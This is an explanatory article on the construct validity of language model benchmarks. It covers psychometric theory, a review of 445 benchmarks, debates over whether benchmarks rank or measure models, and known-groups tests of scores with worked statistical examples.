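# Construct validity of language model benchmarks, and confounds such as response length

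## What it means for a benchmark to measure an ability

Researchers, developers and regulators compare language models, which are programs that generate text, largely by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. People usually take the score as evidence of something wider than performance on those items, such as reasoning or knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that interpretation. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence, and researchers who evaluate language models have recently adopted it.

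*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, separates the ability that the designers of the benchmark GSM8K had in mind (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (short word problems from grade-school mathematics) and the scoring rule (an exact match with a stored answer). The score depends directly on the task and the scoring rule, so treating it as a measure of the ability requires an argument.

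### From 90% to "can do mathematics"

Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark and somebody concludes that it can do mathematics. That conclusion goes far beyond the benchmark's questions, and it has to, because people rarely care about those particular questions. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users want to know whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file taxes or price insurance.

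Factors other than mathematical ability could produce the 90%. The model may have seen the items and their answers in its training text. If the items are multiple-choice with four options, a model that can solve 87 out of 100 and guesses at the other 13 will score about 90. The wording of the options may give the answer away. The items may also cover only a narrow, convenient part of mathematics. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore poor evidence about problems with awkward numbers. Developers may publish only their best results. Some of the stored answers may also be wrong, in which case a model loses marks for answering those items correctly.

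When answers are too open-ended for exact matching, a benchmark may use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The judge may favor answers because they are confidently phrased or long. Researchers often measure length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Some of these explanations are easy to test. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. A person who understood the arithmetic would get the same answer whether the apples belonged to Anna or Omar, so a large change is evidence that the original score didn't measure mathematical ability alone.

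### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

Mathematical ability is a construct, a property that people infer from behaviour because nobody can observe it directly. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It is necessary, because a score that changes at random cannot support any conclusion about a construct, but it is not sufficient.

Suppose two models take the same 100-item benchmark three times. Model A's training text contained 80 of the items with their answers. Each time, it reproduces those 80 answers and solves 10 of the other 20 items. Model B has seen none of the items and works out the answers to about 70. Both models then take 100 new items of the same difficulty.

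| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70 |

The three runs of the original benchmark give nearly identical results, with A about 20 points ahead of B each time. On new items, B leads by 20 points. Another hundred runs of the original benchmark would have measured A's lead on it more precisely but still ranked the two in the wrong order.

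Agreement between scorers has the same limit, because raters can agree perfectly about tasks that do not represent the intended ability (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*). Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks, and this result would be highly repeatable because their behaviour would hardly vary.

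### Correlation and confounds

Most checks on validity compare two sets of scores, usually with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. A coefficient near 1 means that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the other. A coefficient near 0 means little or no such tendency, and a negative coefficient means that high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other.

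Two versions are common. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves and reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient first replaces each score by its rank, so it reaches 1 whenever both benchmarks put the models in the same order. The two can disagree badly. Here are two invented cases with five models each:

| Scores on one benchmark | Scores on the other | Pearson | Spearman |
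|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 2, 3, 5, 10, 80 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 50, 51, 52, 53, 90 | 13, 12, 11, 10, 80 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In the top row, one benchmark is so hard that most of the models score near zero, which bends the line but doesn't change the models' order. In the bottom row, one strong model scores far above four weak ones. That gap alone raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.99, even though the two benchmarks rank the four weak models in opposite orders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings and so uses Spearman's coefficient, while the earlier studies that Kearns reviews report Pearson's, so their figures are not interchangeable.

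Neither coefficient identifies a cause. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Age is a confound, meaning a feature that varies with the thing being compared and offers another explanation of the result. Response length can also be a confound when comparing language models. If a judge model prefers the model whose final answers (excluding any written reasoning) are longer, either better content or greater length could explain the preference.

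### How construct validity entered psychology

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what a tester should investigate before publishing a test. Testers could already correlate a test with a criterion, meaning an outcome of practical interest such as job performance, or define a field of content and sample items from it. Neither approach suited a test of anxiety, for example, because no outcome or list of questions defines anxiety. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases, and two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), worked out the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

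Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without further interpretation, but if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. The test correlates 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest among four diagnostic groups. Correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. Together, these results fit anxiety and not ambition, though none of them is decisive alone.

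A pattern fits if it matches a theory that specifies in advance which things should go together. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that link constructs to one another and to observable behaviour. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so people who hold different theories cannot share a validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades one that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the other that it does not. The same problem can arise with "reasoning". Desai and colleagues note that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that one is invalid, or that their designers had different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

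Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to state how valid a test is. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance (spread in scores) that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The estimated share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than just calling the test "valid".

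Their remarks on coaching apply to language models with little change. A rise in a pupil's test score after coaching supports the test if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on problems that resemble a benchmark can test it on unfamiliar problems to see whether more than the benchmark score has improved.

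### Two ways for a score to mislead

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret test scores, not of the test itself. Scores on a mathematics benchmark could therefore support the claim that a model solves school word problems without supporting the claim that it reasons well.

Messick named two threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a mathematics benchmark would if it contained only arithmetic. Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the intended construct. Messick used the second term only for reliable variance, which repeating a test does not remove, as in the example of models A and B.

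Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject. In a reading test, pupils who already know the passage by heart get higher scores. For language models, requiring an unusual output format could lower scores, and memorised test items plainly raise them.

Deciding what is irrelevant to the ability being tested takes judgement. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. A language model's longer answer raises the same difficulty, because the extra words may be padding or the explanation the user needed.

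### Must the ability exist?

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. A vocabulary test would not be a valid measure of children's height, however well the two correlated.

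The causal view explains why correlation alone feels unsatisfying, but it is hard to apply to language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models might eventually identify such an attribute, but Freiesleben argues that so far it has mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow things, such as particular places or addition. Freiesleben also thinks it would be too restrictive to stop speaking of measuring abilities in models, as a defender of the causal view might reply that people should, because such language helps people describe and predict what models do.

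Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network view, and thinks Messick explains too little about what a construct is. Borsboom and colleagues objected to the network view because few terms in psychology have a network rich enough to fix their meaning. Freiesleben answers that richer networks are feasible for language models, since it is easy to run one model on dozens of benchmarks but difficult to give the same people dozens of tests.

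Both sides of this dispute have reason to look for systematic correlations between scores on different benchmarks, because an ability that causes scores on several benchmarks should make those scores correlate. They disagree about what to conclude when the correlations appear. A follower of Borsboom would still want to rule out another common cause, such as model size, and that demand is reasonable whether or not one thinks abilities exist.

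### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists draw on several kinds of evidence about what a score means:

- Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct fairly.
- Criterion evidence shows that scores match or predict an outcome outside the test, such as success at real work.
- A known-groups comparison checks that a score separates groups already known to differ on the construct, as churchgoers and non-churchgoers should differ on a scale of attitudes to the church.
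- Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same construct agree.
- Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs do not all rise and fall together.
- Evidence from internal structure shows whether the items hang together as the theory of the construct predicts.
- Evidence from response processes concerns how test-takers arrive at their answers, since a low mathematics score means something different if most errors come from misreading the question.
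- Evidence from change shows whether scores move when the ability changes and stay put when something irrelevant does.

Messick did not require every kind in every case, but did require convergent and discriminant evidence for the proposed meaning.

### Language models as test-takers

Researchers developed all of these methods to test people. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against giving human tests to AI systems. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Their technical argument is about measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group and F for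 the distribution of answers. Unless this holds between people and models, a person and a model with equal scores may differ in ability.

Similar average scores for models and people do not establish that a test measures the same thing in both. On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Such questionnaires word some items in reverse, so a model that picks the same option every time can score near the middle of the scale, close to the human averages.

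Benchmarks written for language models avoid the comparison with people, but statistical problems remain. The methods work best with many independent test-takers from a stable population. Desai and colleagues tested fewer models (53) than benchmarks (56), and the models came from 31 families. Members of a family share a developer, as well as an architecture, training data or a parent model. They tend to have similar scores, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single models. Larger collections exist, but removing redundant models shrinks them. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac started in 2024 with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591.

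Kearns doubts that language models form a statistical population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Size and training compute, which have no human counterpart, affect performance on most tasks at once, so a statistical analysis can mistake them for an ability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of 17 models, goes further and rejects factor analysis, the standard method for finding a few abilities behind many scores, arguing that language models do not meet its assumptions.

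That position seems too strong as a general rule, since researchers can resample by model family and include model size in the analysis. Turnover among models is harder to correct for. Developers replace leading models within months, whereas human test norms drift over decades, so a correlation between two benchmarks among last year's models may not hold among this year's.

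## Defining the ability and choosing the questions

To test whether models can reason, a benchmark designer first has to define reasoning. The designer then picks a task that requires it, selects the items and decides how to score the answers. Later, someone interprets the scores. At any of these steps, the test or its interpretation can depart from the ability the designer meant to measure. The review by Bean and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often designers guard against this.

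The review, which appeared in November 2025, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. Many of these only reported scores for a new technique, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out papers that did not present a new benchmark or that relied on audio or video. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that should have stayed and two that should have been removed. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, then accepted 445 of the 522 papers that passed the screening. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a codebook, a fixed set of questions about the construct, the task, the items, the scoring and the claims.

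### From "reasoning" to a set of items

Reasoning is the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the papers define the construct they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one.

The definition of an ability can decide which model wins. Suppose reasoning consists of continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Model P scores 90, 60 and 30 on the three tasks, and model Q scores 50, 60 and 65. P leads by 60 to 58 if the tasks count equally, but Q leads by 60 to 52.5 if planning counts double. Both weightings are defensible, and a single score for "reasoning" doesn't show which was used. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks treat their construct as a composite of this kind. Most designers who split an ability into parts measured the parts separately,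 so readers can often use the results in the paper to recalculate the score with different weights.

A benchmark task can require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, was described by its designers as a way to probe informal reasoning. They attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. They gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so other teams' scores may partly reflect arithmetic errors. Tests of commonsense reasoning also depend on knowledge, since a model cannot reason about a fact it lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

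Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks avoid the problem by using complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. About 41% include artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what each participant believes.

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the items its designer could have used, and convenience strongly influences which ones are chosen. In the review's results, 42.6% of benchmarks take items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% use human exams or other existing material. Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to obtain, is the only method for 12.3% and part of the method for another 27.0%. (The paper's recommendations give lower figures, 38.2% for all reuse of benchmarks and exams and 27.0% for all convenience sampling, so the exact shares are uncertain.) Only 17.1% draw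 any of their items at random from a defined set. More benchmarks, 55.2%, at least partly rely on mapping out the range of tasks and deliberately picking items from across it. This can give good coverage of the range the designer mapped, but not of tasks the designer left out.

### From answers to a claim

Exact matching against a stored answer contributes to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and is the only method in 40.7%. It is easy to run and consistent, but in a test of reasoning it gives full marks for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning and none for good reasoning with a slip in the last line. About a fifth of benchmarks also require a structured output format, which is itself difficult for some models. Judge models score at least some of the answers in 17.1% of benchmarks.

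Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare results. This omission matters most for small benchmarks. On 100 items, a lead of 72 to 68 has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the two models' successes are independent, so it is very weak evidence of which model is better.

More than half of the papers (53.4%) offer evidence that their benchmark is valid. About a third compare their results with those on similar benchmarks, and about a third with human performance. The review also counts 31.2% as comparing their results with those from a more realistic setting, but most of these papers have benchmarks that reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers actually made the comparison.

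Reviewers found that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and 18 did not. Designers seem to be fairly careful in their papers, and much of the overclaiming probably happens after publication. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) observes that people support claims of general reasoning with results on narrow tests such as graduate-level exam questions. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that comparisons between models have largely moved from reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers choose which benchmarks to highlight. Readers of these announcements may see a score labelled "reasoning" without the definition they need to interpret it.

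### How far to trust the review

Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers. Bean and colleagues corrected the reviewers' rate of agreement for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa, κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect. It averaged 0.52 over 30 questions, which is moderate. On the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defines its construct, the reviewers agreed 53.7% of the time, so κ = (0.537 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.07. For the method of choosing items, κ was 0.12.

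The 78.2% figure for defined constructs is therefore weak evidence about how many papers contain a definition. If two experts cannot agree on whether a paper defines "reasoning", the definition probably does little to clarify what the score means, although the experts may also have disagreed because the codebook's question was too vague. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024.

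Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the construct, say what it excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that the task requires, including the output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. If items come from an earlier dataset, report its limitations and compare results with the original.
5. Check whether models have already seen the items, and keep some items private.
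6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability.
8. Argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

They apply the list to GSM8K and conclude that the benchmark is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they doubt its use as a test of logical reasoning. Constructing GSM8K more carefully would not resolve this doubt, which is about what reasoning is and whether any set of word problems could represent it.

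### Starting from a theory of abilities

Freiesleben argues that designers of reasoning benchmarks risk leaving out important parts of a complex ability because they write a test for it directly. Freiesleben proposes that they first set out a nomological network of the kind that Cronbach and Meehl described.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities that has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). The top level is a single general factor, introduced to explain why people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

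The designer then builds a benchmark for each narrow task. One item might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21). If two teams independently build benchmarks for continuing sequences, their scores should agree closely. The reasoning score is a weighted average over the narrow tasks, and the designer checks it against the rest of the network. For example, the reasoning score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results do not fit, the designer revises either the tests or the theory.

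This procedure defines "reasoning" in a way that evidence can contradict. Under it, GSM8K could supply at most one part of a reasoning score. The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may occupy a different place among a language model's abilities. Freiesleben still defends the human theory as a starting point, because readers will understand the word "reasoning" as they do when they apply it to one another. Someone who hears that a model reasons well will expect it to have other abilities that accompany reasoning in people.

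Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which does not fit the human theory. The tests could be poor, or the theory could be wrong about models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if models really do combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, designers who follow that advice for long could keep changing sound benchmarks until the results resembled a human mind. A mismatch that persists when other teams write new tests should count against applying the human theory to models. It would also suggest that users who take the word "reasoning" in its ordinary sense will expect too much.

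### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can adequately represent a general ability such as "domain-independent reasoning". The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but finds an arbitrary set of rooms, including one devoted to carrots.

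Raji and colleagues examine two benchmarks that people have treated as general. GLUE is a collection of English tasks for testing language understanding. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues count eight main tasks, of which four concern whether one piece of text follows from another and none covers how context changes what a speaker means. The categories in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, came from a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of the images came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

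Raji and colleagues contrast benchmarks of "general language understanding" with the shared tests that speech recognition and machine translation researchers adopted in the 1980s. Those tests had a narrow practical purpose, so researchers could check whether the test resembled the job. General language understanding has no specific job to compare a test with, and Raji and colleagues do not think adding tasks would solve this problem.

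A limited number of questions can be enough if they are drawn at random from a known larger set. If somebody drew 1,000 items at random from a million school word problems, a model's score on them would estimate its success rate on the full million to within about three percentage points. But nobody has a full set of problems to sample from for reasoning in general, or a rule for how often each kind of problem should appear in it.

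Their conclusion is therefore convincing when "reasoning" is left undefined, but less so when a particular theory defines it, because the theory can determine which kinds of task belong and how much each should count. Raji and colleagues themselves complain that designers did not choose tasks based on theories of the abilities involved, and Freiesleben's proposal would at least answer that complaint. It would not answer their other point, that every dataset comes from some language, place and period. For example, a syllogism benchmark in English does not show how a model handles the same arguments in Hindi.

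Raji and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, and study broader abilities with other methods, such as testing on deliberately difficult cases, analyzing errors, and removing one component of a system to see what changes.

### Ranking without measuring

Another way to defend benchmarks is to make a narrower claim about what they show. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, and that scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. His 2026 book of the same title reaches the same conclusion, according to Agenda Bookshop's description.

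The best evidence comes from computer vision. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt describes a more demanding test, in which researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked the same as on ImageNet.

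Hardt does not extend this confidence to current language models. Vision researchers could train every model on the same data, but developers of language models use different and often secret training data. A worse model may therefore rank higher because it had more practice at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that such practice may explain why one model family seems better than another. In its introduction to an October 2026 interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Quanta Magazine reports that he believes benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

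Hardt also points out that rankings over many tasks can be unstable. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three benchmarks, and model A beats model B on two of them. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that finish last on the first two benchmarks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

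Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested a remedy for unequal practice. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of about 76% of pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it. The tau between the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks with a method that needs no training examples.

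These results support Hardt's diagnosis, at least for the fairly small models in the 2026 study, none of which had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The new ranking predicts which model will do best after equal preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. But somebody who will use a model as released needs to know how it performs now, including any advantage from past practice.

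Ranking models by reasoning also requires some validity. The benchmark's score has to rise whenever reasoning does, which is easier to achieve than measuring how much reasoning there is. Even this weaker requirement can fail if some models have had more practice than others. A more limited claim is that a model that ranks higher on this benchmark will probably rank higher on similar tests. Researchers can check that directly without invoking a construct, but it is no longer a claim about reasoning.

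Koyejo compares the two uses of a benchmark to a compass and a certificate. A developer choosing between two versions of a model can work with a compass, and is usually the one harmed if it points the wrong way. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, which shows whether the system is good enough, because a model ranked first of 61 may still be inadequate.

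## Testing a score against groups known to differ and against outside performance

If a benchmark measures reasoning, its scores should separate groups already known to differ in reasoning and predict performance outside the benchmark.

### How a known-groups comparison works

The researcher first states which group should score higher and why, because almost any pattern of results can look sensible in hindsight. The researcher then chooses the groups using evidence from outside the benchmark, scores them under the same conditions, and measures the gap between their scores. Finally, the researcher looks for other differences between the groups that could explain the gap.

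A common measure of the separation between two groups is the standardised mean difference, d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where M₁ and M₂ are the group means and s is the pooled standard deviation, a typical distance between a score and its own group's mean. If models with reasoning training average 72 on a benchmark, models without it average 60, and s is 10, then d = (72 − 60) / 10 = 1.2.

Researchers can also express the gap as the probability that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. We divide d by √2 because the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the spread of either score. Here Φ(0.85) is about 0.80, so a model from the lower group would outscore one from the higher group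 in about one comparison in five. Without the bell-curve assumption, researchers can compare every member of one group with every member of the other and calculate the share of pairs in which the higher group's member scores higher, counting each tie as half.

The same gap in points can give different values of d. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes 4,238 scenarios generated from instructions to make them simple, moderate or complex. The three groups averaged 16.5, 30.0 and 43.5 on a complexity scale, so each gap was 13.5 points. But scores varied more within the higher groups, so d is about 2.0 for the first gap and 1.2 for the second.

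### Groups available for language models

For a test of reasoning, researchers could use any of these comparisons:

| Groups | Expected to score higher | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller versions of a model | Larger | Knowledge, fluency, skill at following instructions |
| Models with and without reasoning training | With | Age, other training data, practice on similar problems |
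| One model with reasoning switched on and off | On | Amount of computation, length of the written reasoning |
| Human experts and novices | Experts | Subject knowledge, experience of exams, motivation |
| Answers built to differ in quality | Better answers | Length, style, anything else the builder changed |

Models of different sizes are the easiest groups to compare, but a difference in their scores is among the hardest to interpret. Larger models usually know more facts, so they would also outscore smaller ones on a trivia quiz. Higher scores for larger models are therefore not enough to show that a test measures reasoning.

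Switching reasoning on and off in one model holds its stored knowledge constant. It also changes how much the model writes before answering, and adjusting for that length can remove part of the benefit of reasoning. Comparing separately trained models introduces more differences. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and settings on legal exam questions and on prompts drawn from real court cases. GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 points higher on the exams at high reasoning effort than at medium, but only 1.8 points higher on the cases. The "thinking" version of Qwen3 Max scored 0.7 points lower than the standard version on the exams and 0.3 higher on the cases. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 5.7 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the exams but 1.5 lower on the cases. Han and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate reasoning from differences in version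 and size. Whether the exam appears valid would probably depend on the pair chosen, since the GPT-5.5 pair shows the expected gain on the exam and the Qwen pair does not.

Comparing known groups requires independent evidence that the groups differ. If the main evidence that one model reasons better than another is its score on other reasoning benchmarks, the comparison shows little more than that the benchmarks agree. Comparing human experts with novices avoids this circularity because their training and careers are independent evidence. But a test that separates experts from novices may measure something different in models, which is the problem of measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues raised.

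Researchers have the most control when they construct answers to differ in quality. They could insert an error into a correct proof without changing its length or style, then check whether a judge model lowers the score. This tests the scoring rule, but not whether the benchmark's questions require reasoning.

### An example with four ordered groups

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, used known groups to test a rating of how widely a model's recommendation holds. Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students. The recommendation has no warrant if it lacks support even for college students in general. It has conditional warrant if it holds for them in general but not for some subgroup, such as art students. It has basic warrant if it holds for every reasonable subgroup but not for some wider or related group, such as high-school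 students. It has strong warrant if it holds for those wider and related groups too.

The rating for each question depends on how the model behaves when the procedure repeats the question, rewords it, narrows the context and then broadens it. The rating is "no warrant" if the model's recommendation changes under repetition or rewording, "conditional" if it changes under narrowing, "basic" if it changes under broadening, and "strong" if it never changes.

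For the known-groups test, Vardi and Sedoc used ten sets of four prompts, with one prompt in each set for each level of warrant. Subject experts wrote five of the sets and reviewed the other five, which the researchers wrote. The experts and researchers settled the expected levels before the models were tested. The known groups are the four levels, with ten prompts each, rather than groups of models. Six models each answered all 40 prompts, giving six separate tests of whether the ratings distinguish between recommendations. The results do not show whether the ratings could rank models by ability.

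The main analysis used Page's test for an ordered trend. It ranks the four ratings within each set from 1 to 4, gives ties their average rank, and sums the ranks for each expected level. The statistic is L = R₁ + 2R₂ + 3R₃ + 4R₄, where R₁ is the total for the "no warrant" prompts and R₄ the total for the "strong" ones. With ten sets, L averages 250 if the ratings are unrelated to the experts' levels and reaches 300 if every set is in the expected order. The table gives the average rating at each expected level, with "no warrant" counted as 0 and "strong" as 3.

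| Model | None | Conditional | Basic | Strong | L | p-value | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 267.5 | 0.035 | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 281.5 | <0.001 | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 258.0 | 0.208 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 280.0 | <0.001 | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 286.0 | <0.001 | 60.0% |
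| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 274.0 | 0.004 | 40.0% |

Five of the six models showed the expected trend. GPT-4.1 nano did not, because its recommendations were so unstable that 36 of the 40 prompts received "no warrant" and the other four "strong". Its ratings matched the experts' on 30% of prompts, but rating every prompt "no warrant" would have matched on 25%.

Vardi and Sedoc also ran the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which ignores the sets and compares every pair of prompts from different levels. Counting ties as half, the prompt from the higher level received the higher rating in 81% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for GPT-4.1 nano. The result for GPT-4.1 nano narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0504). Its result on a third test, which measured how far the ratings were from the experts' levels, was narrowly significant (p = 0.043). These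 results are compatible with GPT-4.1 nano having a slight ability to distinguish the levels, too weak to be of much use.

For the other models, the averages are more convincing than the individual ratings. Even GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the experts about 40% of the prompts, and a user deciding whether to trust one recommendation needs that recommendation's rating to be right. The prompts with strong warrant may also have involved easier decisions. In a separate set of 100 prompts, people agreed more on prompts with higher ratings. Adjusting for people's response times, a rough measure of difficulty, barely weakened this link, but that check did not cover the 40 prompts in the known-groups test.

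### Why separation is not enough

A valid score should separate groups that really differ in the construct. If a score does not separate them, it may be invalid, but the groups may also be too small, or the items so easy or so hard that everyone scores about the same. Separation does not prove that the score is valid, because any other trait that differs between the groups could have produced it.

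In the scenarios of varying complexity, the intended level accounted for 59% of the variance in the complexity scores, a very strong separation. But if the generator wrote longer scenarios when asked for complex ones, a word count would also separate the groups. According to the paper, the result does not establish a relationship with human outcomes, such as how long people take to decide or how many errors they make.

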